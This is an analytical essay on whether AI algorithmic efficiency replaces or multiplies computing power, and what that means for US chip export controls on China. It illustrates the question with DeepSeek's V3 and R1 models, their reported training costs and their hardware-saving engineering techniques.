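# Algorithmic Efficiency and Chip Export Controls: Do Better Methods Replace Computing Power or Multiply It?

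## The DeepSeek releases and the two arguments about chips

In artificial intelligence, algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. It has risen for years because researchers keep finding better ways to build and train models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, on the view that a rival needs computing power and Washington can withhold it. Better methods may weaken that policy by letting a company manage with fewer chips, or they may make every chip more productive, in which case whoever holds the most chips may gain the most. The question mostly interested specialists until the winter of 2024–25, when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released models close to the best American ones and reported a strikingly low training cost.

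### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the quantity of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI models. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how good they are and how long they run. These chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. Developers split the work of a large model across thousands of chips, so the speed at which chips pass data to one another matters as well as the speed of each chip. The first American export rule depended on this data-transfer speed.

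Training produces a model in two stages. In pretraining, a program runs through vast amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Inference means running the finished model, as when it answers a user's question. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, two policy researchers writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of AI companies' compute goes to serving users. That was before the spread of "reasoning" models, which calculate at length before they answer. Labs also use inference to generate training data for their next models, so a shortage of chips for inference can slow development too.

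Algorithmic efficiency covers everything other than the chips: the design of the model, the choice of data, and the software that keeps the hardware busy. Researchers measure an improvement by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 29, 2025. If it costs $10 million to train a model that solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks, a twofold multiplier cuts that cost to $5 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10.

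Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab with 10,000 chips and methods twice as efficient as last year's has the effective compute of 20,000 chips running last year's methods. Relative compute is one actor's compute divided by another's. Both matter for a constrained lab, meaning one with limited access to advanced chips because of export controls. The lab's effective compute can double in a year while its relative compute falls.

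### The American chip controls, 2022–2026

The controls have changed several times, often in answer to a chip or a business arrangement that the previous rule had left legal.

- October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, announced the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The part on chips took effect on October 21. It caught chips that combined high computing power with fast data transfer to other chips.

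- March 2023. Nvidia was by now selling China the H800, a version of its flagship H100 that complied with the rule. A chip industry source told Reuters, for *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, that the main change was a cut in the chip-to-chip transfer rate to about half. For DeepSeek's purposes, in Heim and Huang's judgment, the H800 performed much like the H100.

- October 17, 2023. The bureau closed that gap with *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. It dropped the transfer-rate test, so that computing power alone could bring a chip under control, and added a limit on "performance density" to head off new workarounds. It also required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The rule took effect in mid-November. As Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*,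 reported, Nvidia lost the right to sell two of its key chips to Chinese customers.

- April 9, 2025. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was weaker for training but good at inference, and it had been legal to sell without a license. On this date the government told Nvidia that it now needed one. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August the government licensed some H20 sales, but little revenue followed.

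- January 15, 2026. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025 that the much stronger H200 could go to approved Chinese customers, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) recounts. The bureau put this into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions include testing in the United States and a cap: shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American users.

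- November 19, 2026. The rule now in force on rented computing took effect. Until then a Chinese company could use advanced American chips in a data center abroad without ever owning one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply such chips to any data center, wherever it stands, that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's power. That is roughly 760 H200s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

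Fewer chips reached Chinese data centers than the H200 decision allowed. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). One obstacle was that Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. The new rule on rented computing was barely two weeks old in early December 2026.

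### What DeepSeek released, and how the market took it

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a pretrained model, in late December 2024. The company trained it on about 2,000 H800s and put the cost of the final training run at about $6 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed attempts. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, at the time of President Trump's inauguration. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, and its results were similar to those of o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, the internal numbers needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware could use them.

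Benchmark results for a preview of R1 had been public since November, and specialists had noticed V3 in December. The wider public noticed only in the last week of January, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported. On January 27 the Nasdaq fell more than 3 percent and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

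The fall in Nvidia's share price makes sense if the news means that a strong model needs only a few thousand second-rate chips, so the world will buy fewer chips than investors had assumed. Amodei found the fall "baffling". The two arguments below have the same disagreement about export controls.

### The argument that efficiency multiplies chips

One side held that DeepSeek's success left the case for controls standing. In its strongest form, which can be called the multiplier argument, the reasoning goes like this:

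1. A model's performance rises steadily with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. A better method therefore multiplies whatever compute a lab already has. If one lab has ten times the chips of another and both adopt the method, the first still has ten times the effective compute.
3. Better methods spread. Labs publish them, copy them or find them independently, so no country keeps an efficiency gain to itself for long.
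4. More capable models are worth so much that labs put what they save into training still better ones, and lower prices bring in more users. Total demand for compute rises.
5. Chips do not spread as ideas do. A government can keep them from a rival in the quantities that matter, even if some get through.
6. So relative compute decides who leads, and efficiency gains leave the case for export controls intact or strengthen it.

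Amodei's essay contains all six steps. It treats V3 as an expected point on a long-running trend, in which the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had got there first, and expected American companies to soon apply the same ideas to training runs costing billions of dollars. The essay bases the fifth step on scale. Smugglers might hide a $1 billion trade, about the cost of DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000 chips, but could hardly hide a $100 billion one. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The essay presents its case in terms of national security. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also competes with DeepSeek, and the controls restrict DeepSeek's supply of chips but not Anthropic's.

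Heim and Huang reached a more guarded version of the same conclusion, and had no evident commercial stake in it. They argued that any efficiency gain has an access effect, which lets actors with less compute reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets a given amount of compute produce a better model. They thought DeepSeek had shown the access effect, and that the performance effect would "probably" follow at companies with larger clusters. They also thought it was too early to judge the controls. By their reckoning, effective restrictions dated only from October 2023, and Chinese companies were still running data centers built before then, so the test would come when those needed replacing. As evidence that the shortage was real, they quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and never money.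 But they conceded that AI capabilities would reach other countries whatever Washington did, and saw the controls as a way to delay this.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, contributed only the fourth step. In a social media post in January 2025, he predicted that people would use far more AI as it became more efficient, an example of the Jevons effect. Microsoft rents out computing power and was then spending heavily on data centers, so it stood to gain if he was right. The post took no position on export controls.

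Nadella asserted only one step of an argument that combines three claims: efficiency multiplies compute, it spreads to everyone, and it raises total demand. Each could be true without the others. A method might multiply compute but stay secret. Its discoverer would then gain ground, and that could be a lab constrained by export controls. A method might spread everywhere while demand stayed flat because buyers had all the AI they wanted, and a modest stock of chips would then be enough for anyone. Or demand might soar while the new methods helped small clusters more than large ones, and Nvidia would have record sales while the American lead shrank. Evidence for only one of these claims therefore doesn't yet support the conclusion about controls.

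### The argument that efficiency replaces chips

The other side drew the opposite lesson. Its reasoning, the substitution argument, can be set out in the same way:

1. DeepSeek, working under export controls, came close to the best American models with a fraction of the compute.
2. Good methods can therefore stand in for chips that a lab does not have.
3. Scarcity drives engineers to find such methods. A lab that can always fill another building with chips has less reason to economize.
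4. Export controls create the scarcity, and so help to bring about the efficiency that defeats them. They also leak, through a black market in chips and through computers rented abroad.
5. In time China will make advanced chips of its own, and will then have both the chips and the methods.
6. So the controls fail to hold back Chinese AI and may speed it up, while American companies lose sales.

The clearest early statement is Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published on the same day as Amodei's essay. Its central claim is that "scarcity fosters innovation." It acknowledges that part of its case depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, and mentions an unconfirmed suggestion that the company had more computing power than it had disclosed. It recommends that the United States outpace China through domestic investment and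 light regulation, and stop trying to slow it down. Brookings, a research institution, discloses on the page that it receives unrestricted donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and says they did not influence the piece. Some of those companies sell computing services around the world and would have more customers under looser rules.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long opposed the controls for a related reason. According to Fortune (2025), he objected that they encourage Chinese alternatives to American chips and shut American companies out of the market. This objection supports the fifth and sixth steps but has little to do with algorithms. Nvidia had a clear financial interest, since in May 2025 it expected the new H20 restriction to reduce its revenue by about $8 billion in a single quarter. Its interests also match part of each argument, because a chip seller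 benefits if efficiency raises demand for chips, which is a premise of the multiplier argument, and if the controls are lifted, which is the conclusion of the other argument.

The two essays of January 29 contradict each other on at least one point of fact. Brookings describes DeepSeek's efficient methods as "a direct result" of the controls. Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause, and says that DeepSeek, with its reported 50,000 chips, did not have far fewer resources than American companies. If he is right, DeepSeek is a poor example of the effects of scarcity.

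The substitution argument also has a modest form and an ambitious one. The modest form is that the controls have failed, because a good enough lab can do without the chips they withhold. The ambitious form is that the controls have backfired, because Chinese labs would have invented less if they had been free to buy those chips. Someone could accept the modest form and reject the ambitious one, which requires that the shortage caused engineers to invent more. Neither form requires that chips no longer matter. Brookings itself expects a China with its own leading chips and efficient methods to have "a powerful combination", which it could hardly be unless more compute were still useful after the methods had improved.

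## How efficiency can both multiply computing power and replace it

A single formula lies behind both arguments. Write C for the compute that a lab puts into training a model, A for its algorithmic efficiency and E for its effective compute. Then

E = A × C

and the model's performance rises with E. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, shows on one graph that an improvement in A has two readings.

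If performance is held fixed, A and C are substitutes. A model that needs 100 units of effective compute takes 100 units of compute when A is 1 and only 25 when A is 4, so each doubling of efficiency halves the chips a lab needs to reach that level. If the number of chips is held fixed instead, A and C are complements, because A multiplies every unit of C. One more unit of compute adds one unit of effective compute when A is 1 and four when A is 4. Better methods therefore increase the effective compute that each extra chip adds, but the dispute over diminishing returns is about whether they also increase the performance it adds.

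So "efficiency replaces chips" and "efficiency multiplies chips" can both be true of the same discovery. For export controls, what matters is how one lab compares with another. Dividing the formula for one lab by the formula for the other gives

E₁ / E₂ = (A₁ / A₂) × (C₁ / C₂)

If both labs use the same methods, A₁ / A₂ equals 1 however good those methods are, and the labs differ only in compute. A lab with fewer chips can make up for the shortage only with more efficient methods that the other lab doesn't have.

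### Two labs and a fourfold gain

Suppose a large lab has 80 units of compute and a small lab has 10, and three levels of performance need 30, 60 and 300 units of effective compute. The table shows what happens when someone finds a method four times as efficient.

| Case | Large lab's effective compute | Small lab's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 80 (reaches levels 30 and 60) | 10 (reaches none) | 8 to 1 |
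| Both labs have the gain | 320 (reaches all three) | 40 (reaches level 30) | 8 to 1 |
| Only the small lab has it | 80 (reaches levels 30 and 60) | 40 (reaches level 30) | 2 to 1 |

The small lab reaches the same level in the second and third cases. An observer who saw only its new model, which reached level 30 with a third of the compute previously needed, could not tell whether the gain was shared or private. The difference would show later, in what the large lab built next. DeepSeek's releases showed that a lab with modest compute had reached a level other labs had already reached, which fits either case.

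Even with a private fourfold gain, the small lab stays behind, because it would need an eightfold gain to draw level. The ratio of efficiencies can also favor the large lab. Heim and Huang quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "we need twice the computing power to achieve the same results", and twice as much again because of a gap in data efficiency. They call this a fourfold compute disadvantage, but in the formula it belongs to A, so it multiplies any shortage of chips and would turn an eightfold gap into a 32-fold one.

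*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the size of developers' private efficiency advantages from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It models each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as a function of its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over that time. With compute and release period held equal, Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage.

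A private advantage can evidently be big enough to cancel an eightfold shortage of chips, but the most striking advantages appear among smaller models. Training compute for the best models of each period grew about 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of those models' performance to compute. Their estimates leave out reasoning models such as R1. For some large proprietary models, they relied on outside guesses about training compute, though compute was still the main factor when they dropped those models. Their measure of a developer's efficiency also includes gains from training on the outputs of stronger models, which are not really the developer's own discoveries.

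### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what shared gains imply more than a year before DeepSeek's releases. Their model starts from money. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b, at a rate that depends on the price and quality of hardware, and the budget yields performance p, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency:

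b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, which shifts the curve on a graph of performance against investment. The horizontal shift is the access effect, a lower cost for the same performance. For instance, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The vertical shift is the performance effect, a better model for the same money. In the example of the two labs, the access effect brings the small lab to level 30, and the performance effect brings the large lab to level 300.

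Pilz and colleagues then trace how a new capability spreads through three groups: large investors, secondary companies with moderate budgets, and individuals. As efficiency improves, large investors gain the capability first, secondary companies later and individuals last. By the time individuals have it, large investors have something better. Large investors still reach new capabilities first and can keep their lead if performance has no ceiling.

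This conclusion rests on three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues state and later relax:

- Each actor's investment stays constant. In reality AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones, which widens the gap.
- Everyone has equal access to efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues expected exceptions to favor the leaders, who can hire the best researchers and had begun to keep their methods secret. DeepSeek raised the opposite possibility, a private gain in the hands of a smaller lab.
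- Actors can use only the models they train themselves. Published weights, paid access and theft all let a smaller actor skip the training cost, which narrows the gap.

Export controls are designed to break the second assumption. "Compute efficiency" in this model covers both hardware and methods, and the controls deny a constrained lab the newest chips while still letting it learn new methods. Its money therefore buys less compute than the same money buys an American competitor. A budget that looks adequate in dollars may be small when measured in compute, the only unit the formula uses.

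The model is theoretical, and the slopes of its curves are not empirical estimates. If the curve is nearly flat at the top, a large investor can reach each new level first and gain very little from it. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary by Heim and Pilz, therefore calls it "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

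### Amodei's shifting curve

In Amodei's illustration of the curve, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40 percent, and a $100 million model might solve 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. A compute multiplier shifts the whole curve toward lower costs, so a twofold multiplier halves the cost of reaching any given score.

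On such a curve, a lab with eight times as much compute scores about 18 points higher. If both labs become four times as efficient, both scores rise by about 12 points and the gap between them stays the same.

Multipliers also compound if they do not overlap. Eight of the common small ones, at about 1.2 each, combine to a little more than fourfold, and two of the medium ones, at about 2 each, combine to about fourfold. One of the rare tenfold multipliers would put the small lab ahead of the large one, at 100 units to 80, for as long as the small lab kept it to itself, which depends on how quickly methods spread. The formula also treats a multiplier as the same for every lab. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper on training methods, allows it to vary with the amount of compute, so even a shared gain can change the ratio between the labs.

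Amodei uses the cost trend to argue that V3 contained no large private gain. He estimates that costs fall fourfold each year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. A model of V3's quality should therefore cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. V3 reportedly cost $6 million to train and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so V3 was on the trend at best.

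This calculation depends on the fourfold rate, which is Amodei's guess. His team's 2020 estimate, which counted only algorithmic progress, was 1.68-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for better methods and data is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the speed of the access effect. It gives 60-fold a year on one calculation and 16-fold on another. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. If the rate is high, V3's low cost is unremarkable. At a twofold rate, Amodei's method predicts a fourfold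 saving instead of an eightfold one, and V3's low cost might then be partly due to methods that only DeepSeek had.

R1 needs a different explanation. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and every lab had only begun to scale it up, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Having more chips matters little while no lab is using many of them. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end as companies scaled up this new stage of training.

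Some defenders of the controls went further and argued that efficiency makes compute matter more. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* describes access to vast computing power as "more crucial than ever", because the performance effect lets the owners of large clusters build more capable models. The formula doesn't support this claim, because a shared gain leaves the ratio unchanged, and on Amodei's curve it also leaves the gap in points unchanged. Compute matters more only if later points are worth more than earlier ones, as Amodei suggests when he writes that a further factor of ten may separate undergraduate from PhD-level skill. Just Security also makes the stronger argument that reasoning models improve the longer they run, so compute would determine both how many AI workers a country can deploy and how good each one is.

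### The "meek models" argument

One version of the substitution argument requires no private advantage. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) accept that efficiency gains are shared and that the leaders' chip advantage keeps growing, but argue that small developers will still catch up because additional compute improves a model less and less.

Their measure of performance is loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. They take the relation between loss L and effective compute from earlier experiments:

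L = 1070 × E^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The rest is avoidable loss, which shrinks as compute grows, but slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every new model forever. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year), so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years, from a starting compute of C₀, the gap in loss is

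1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

With these numbers, the gap widens for a little more than three years and then shrinks toward zero. By the tenth year the leader has more than 300,000 times the meek developer's compute, yet both models are approaching the same floor. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap peaks at about ten years but still shrinks toward zero.

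Applying the same curve to the labs with 80 and 10 units shows how this can happen while the ratio formula holds. The small lab's avoidable loss is always 1.38 times the large lab's. A shared fourfold gain cuts both losses by about 19 percent, so the difference between them shrinks by the same percentage. The ratio of effective compute stays at 8 to 1 but matters less on this measure.

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so Gundlach and colleagues also translate loss into scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, and the gap between the two developers is small, then large, then small again. Much of the final narrowing comes from the ceiling on the fitted curve, which levels off at 80 percent because no model in their data scored higher. When they required several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer.

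Their evidence from actual models is mixed. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models overall and the best in a fixed price range narrowed quickly, but the gap between large and small models seemed to stay constant or grow. Gundlach and colleagues call the data sparse. They also note that the argument assumes a model learns to imitate a fixed body of human text, a limitation that has become more important since. They were unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from synthetic data, since such models can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain.

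### Which measure of performance?

The main reply, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), came a year later from a team that includes all three of the original researchers. The team proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is itself extremely slow (given a mild condition on the shape of the curve). If two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the difference between the logarithms of their compute keeps growing, but the difference becomes constant after taking the logarithm a second time.

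Closely related measures can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose that a task has many steps, that one error ruins it, and that the error rate is proportional to avoidable loss. If the large lab's model fails on 1 step in 100, the small lab's fails on 1.38 in 100. A model with an error rate of ε per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 / ε steps. The next table shows how the shared fourfold gain affects this task length, the error rate and Amodei's straight-line curve, assuming the large lab starts at 40 percent on that curve.

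| Measure | Large lab | Small lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 steps | 1.00, then 0.81 | 1.38, then 1.11 | 0.38, then 0.31 |
| Tasks solved, on Amodei's curve | 40%, then 52% | 22%, then 34% | 18 points, then 18 points |
| Longest task at even odds | 69 steps, then 86 | 50 steps, then 62 | 19 steps, then 24 |

Chips, methods and models are the same in every row. The gap between the labs narrows when measured by error rate and widens when measured by the length of the tasks their models can finish. A better method increases the effective compute that an extra chip adds in every row, but it increases the performance that the chip adds only in the last row. The pattern in the middle row cannot continue indefinitely, because no model can solve more than 100 percent of a set of tasks, so Amodei's line must flatten before it reaches that limit.

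METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task it completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though Fogelson and colleagues point out that some of those horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. In Fogelson and colleagues' own stylized projection, a developer with a constant budget keeps improving its models but falls further behind the leaders. The leaders' time horizon doubles every seven months, while the developer advances at about 55 percent of that speed, doubling its horizon roughly every 13 months.

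Whether that matters depends on the use. Chess programs may keep improving as long as developers add compute, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so small developers have caught up when the goal is to beat people. Users who want reliable answers to short questions will eventually stop noticing the difference between models, though users who want to hand over a month's work may not. In a contest, even a tiny lead can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and litigation as examples, and the same is presumably true of parts of military competition.

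Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to export controls, which can only delay a rival if performance on the measures people care about has a limit, but can sustain a lasting gap if it has none. The delay could still be long, because even on measures with a limit the gap grows before it shrinks. The proof concerns the long run and does not show when a constrained lab would catch up.

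## How Chinese labs trained strong models on restricted chips

DeepSeek described its methods in enough detail to show where V3's efficiency came from and to quantify most of it. Training and running a large model uses three resources: calculation, which is the arithmetic the chips perform; memory, which holds intermediate results and the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts); and bandwidth, which is the speed at which data moves between chips. On the H800, the cut that mattered for AI was in bandwidth. DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the links between chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

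A technique that saves one resource often uses more of another. DeepSeek's most important design choice, a mixture-of-experts architecture, reduced computation but required more communication between chips. This suited the H800 poorly, because the chip matched the H100's computing speed for AI training but had less bandwidth for communicating with other chips. Much of the engineering in V3 deals with this mismatch.

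### Mixture of experts: less calculation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a "dense" model, every token uses every parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, is dense, so each token uses all 405 billion parameters. A mixture of experts replaces most of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a selector that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses only 37 billion. In nearly every layer, the selector sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and one additional expert processes every token.

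DeepSeek had already used this design earlier in 2024 in V2, which has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. According to Zhao and colleagues, training on one token takes 155 billion operations for V2 and 250 billion for V3, compared with 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 therefore needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Llama.

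Using only a few experts for each token saves computation, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be held in memory, and tokens have to travel between chips because the experts sit on different ones. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the chip holding it falls behind while the others wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek-V3's training program instead adjusts the experts' selection scores slightly after each step, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

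### Latent attention: less memory

When a model writes a token, a mechanism called attention compares it with the tokens that came before. For each earlier token, the software stores a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Storing these sets of numbers in a key-value cache avoids having to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users, and it can fill a chip's memory long before the chip runs out of computing power.

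V3 has 128 parallel attention "heads", each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2, stores a compressed list of 512 numbers from which the model can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, the cache is

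576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a less aggressive method to shrink its cache, needs 516,096 bytes per token. With an input of 128,000 tokens, about the most V3 accepts, the cache takes 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 gigabytes for Llama. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

A small cache also takes little storage to keep for reuse. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's own service on H800s, 56.3 percent of input tokens were already in the cache, so each chip could process up to 9,213 input tokens a second instead of 4,026. Such savings also help with training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of practice answers.

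V3 also generates text faster by using a small extra module to predict the token after next. The main model checks each prediction while doing its normal work. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 percent of the predictions pass, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

### Eight-bit training: less of everything

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory and bandwidth, and an H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast, but using them risks larger rounding errors. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so fitting one unusually large number can require a scale so coarse that the small numbers beside it round to zero.

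DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. The chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up many 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2 percent in a preliminary test. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps sensitive operations, including attention, in higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens each, the 8-bit models' loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

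### Hiding the slow links

DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, moving the data took about as long as the calculation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek used a scheduling method called DualPipe to keep data transfers between chips from slowing training much. It feeds small batches of text through the model from both ends at once and pairs them up, so that the chips calculate on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. But DualPipe has to keep two copies of the parameters in memory and use 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage these transfers instead of doing the model's arithmetic.

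V3 also moves less data across the slowest connections. The links inside a server carry about 160 gigabytes a second, while the network between servers carries about 50, so the selector can choose experts in at most four servers for each token. The software sends the token once to each of those servers, and the faster internal links carry it to the right chips. Without the limit, a token could need eight trips over the slow network.

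Finally, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common technique splits a single multiplication among several chips, which must continually exchange results over the links that the export rule had slowed.

### Workarounds and multipliers

Some of these techniques are workarounds for one restricted feature. At best, a workaround makes an H800 as useful as an H100, and it doesn't help a lab that already has H100s. Avoiding tensor parallelism is the clearest example. The four-server limit is only partly a workaround, because unrestricted clusters also have slower networks between servers than within them. DualPipe is also only partly a workaround, because DeepSeek found that it beats earlier schedules even when there is little data to move.

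Mixture of experts, latent attention and 8-bit training are general compute multipliers. They would also get more work out of an H100 in an American data center, because their benefits don't depend on the H800's limited chip-to-chip bandwidth. They account for the largest savings.

The distinction matters because the American rule changed. The October 2022 rule depended on data-transfer speed, and software can compensate for slow transfers by keeping chips calculating while data moves. The October 2023 rule depends on computing power, which software can't make up for in the same way. A lab short of computing power can only find methods that need less of it, and its rivals can use the same methods to get more from their own chips. V3's success on H800s is therefore strong evidence that the first rule restricted a feature good engineers could do without, but much weaker evidence that the second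 did.

### The training arithmetic

A standard estimate of the calculation in pretraining is

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model processes the token, and about four more occur when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter. The table applies the formula to V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, using the token counts and chip-hours that DeepSeek and Meta reported.

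| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama divided by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| Operations per chip-hour | 1.18 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.04 |

V3 needed an eleventh of the chip-hours almost entirely because each token used an eleventh of the parameters (first row). The rest of the engineering got nearly as many operations from an hour on a restricted H800 as from an hour on an H100 (last row), but only with 8-bit arithmetic. In theory that doubles a chip's speed, so DeepSeek used a smaller share of what its chips could do, and much of the 8-bit gain went to making up for slow links and the movement of tokens between chips.

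In DeepSeek's tests of the two models after pretraining, V3 scored 64.4 to Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro and 61.6 to 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama was very slightly better at predicting unseen text, the test closest to loss, with 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548 (lower is better). V3 nearly matched Llama on that test with 9 percent of the compute.

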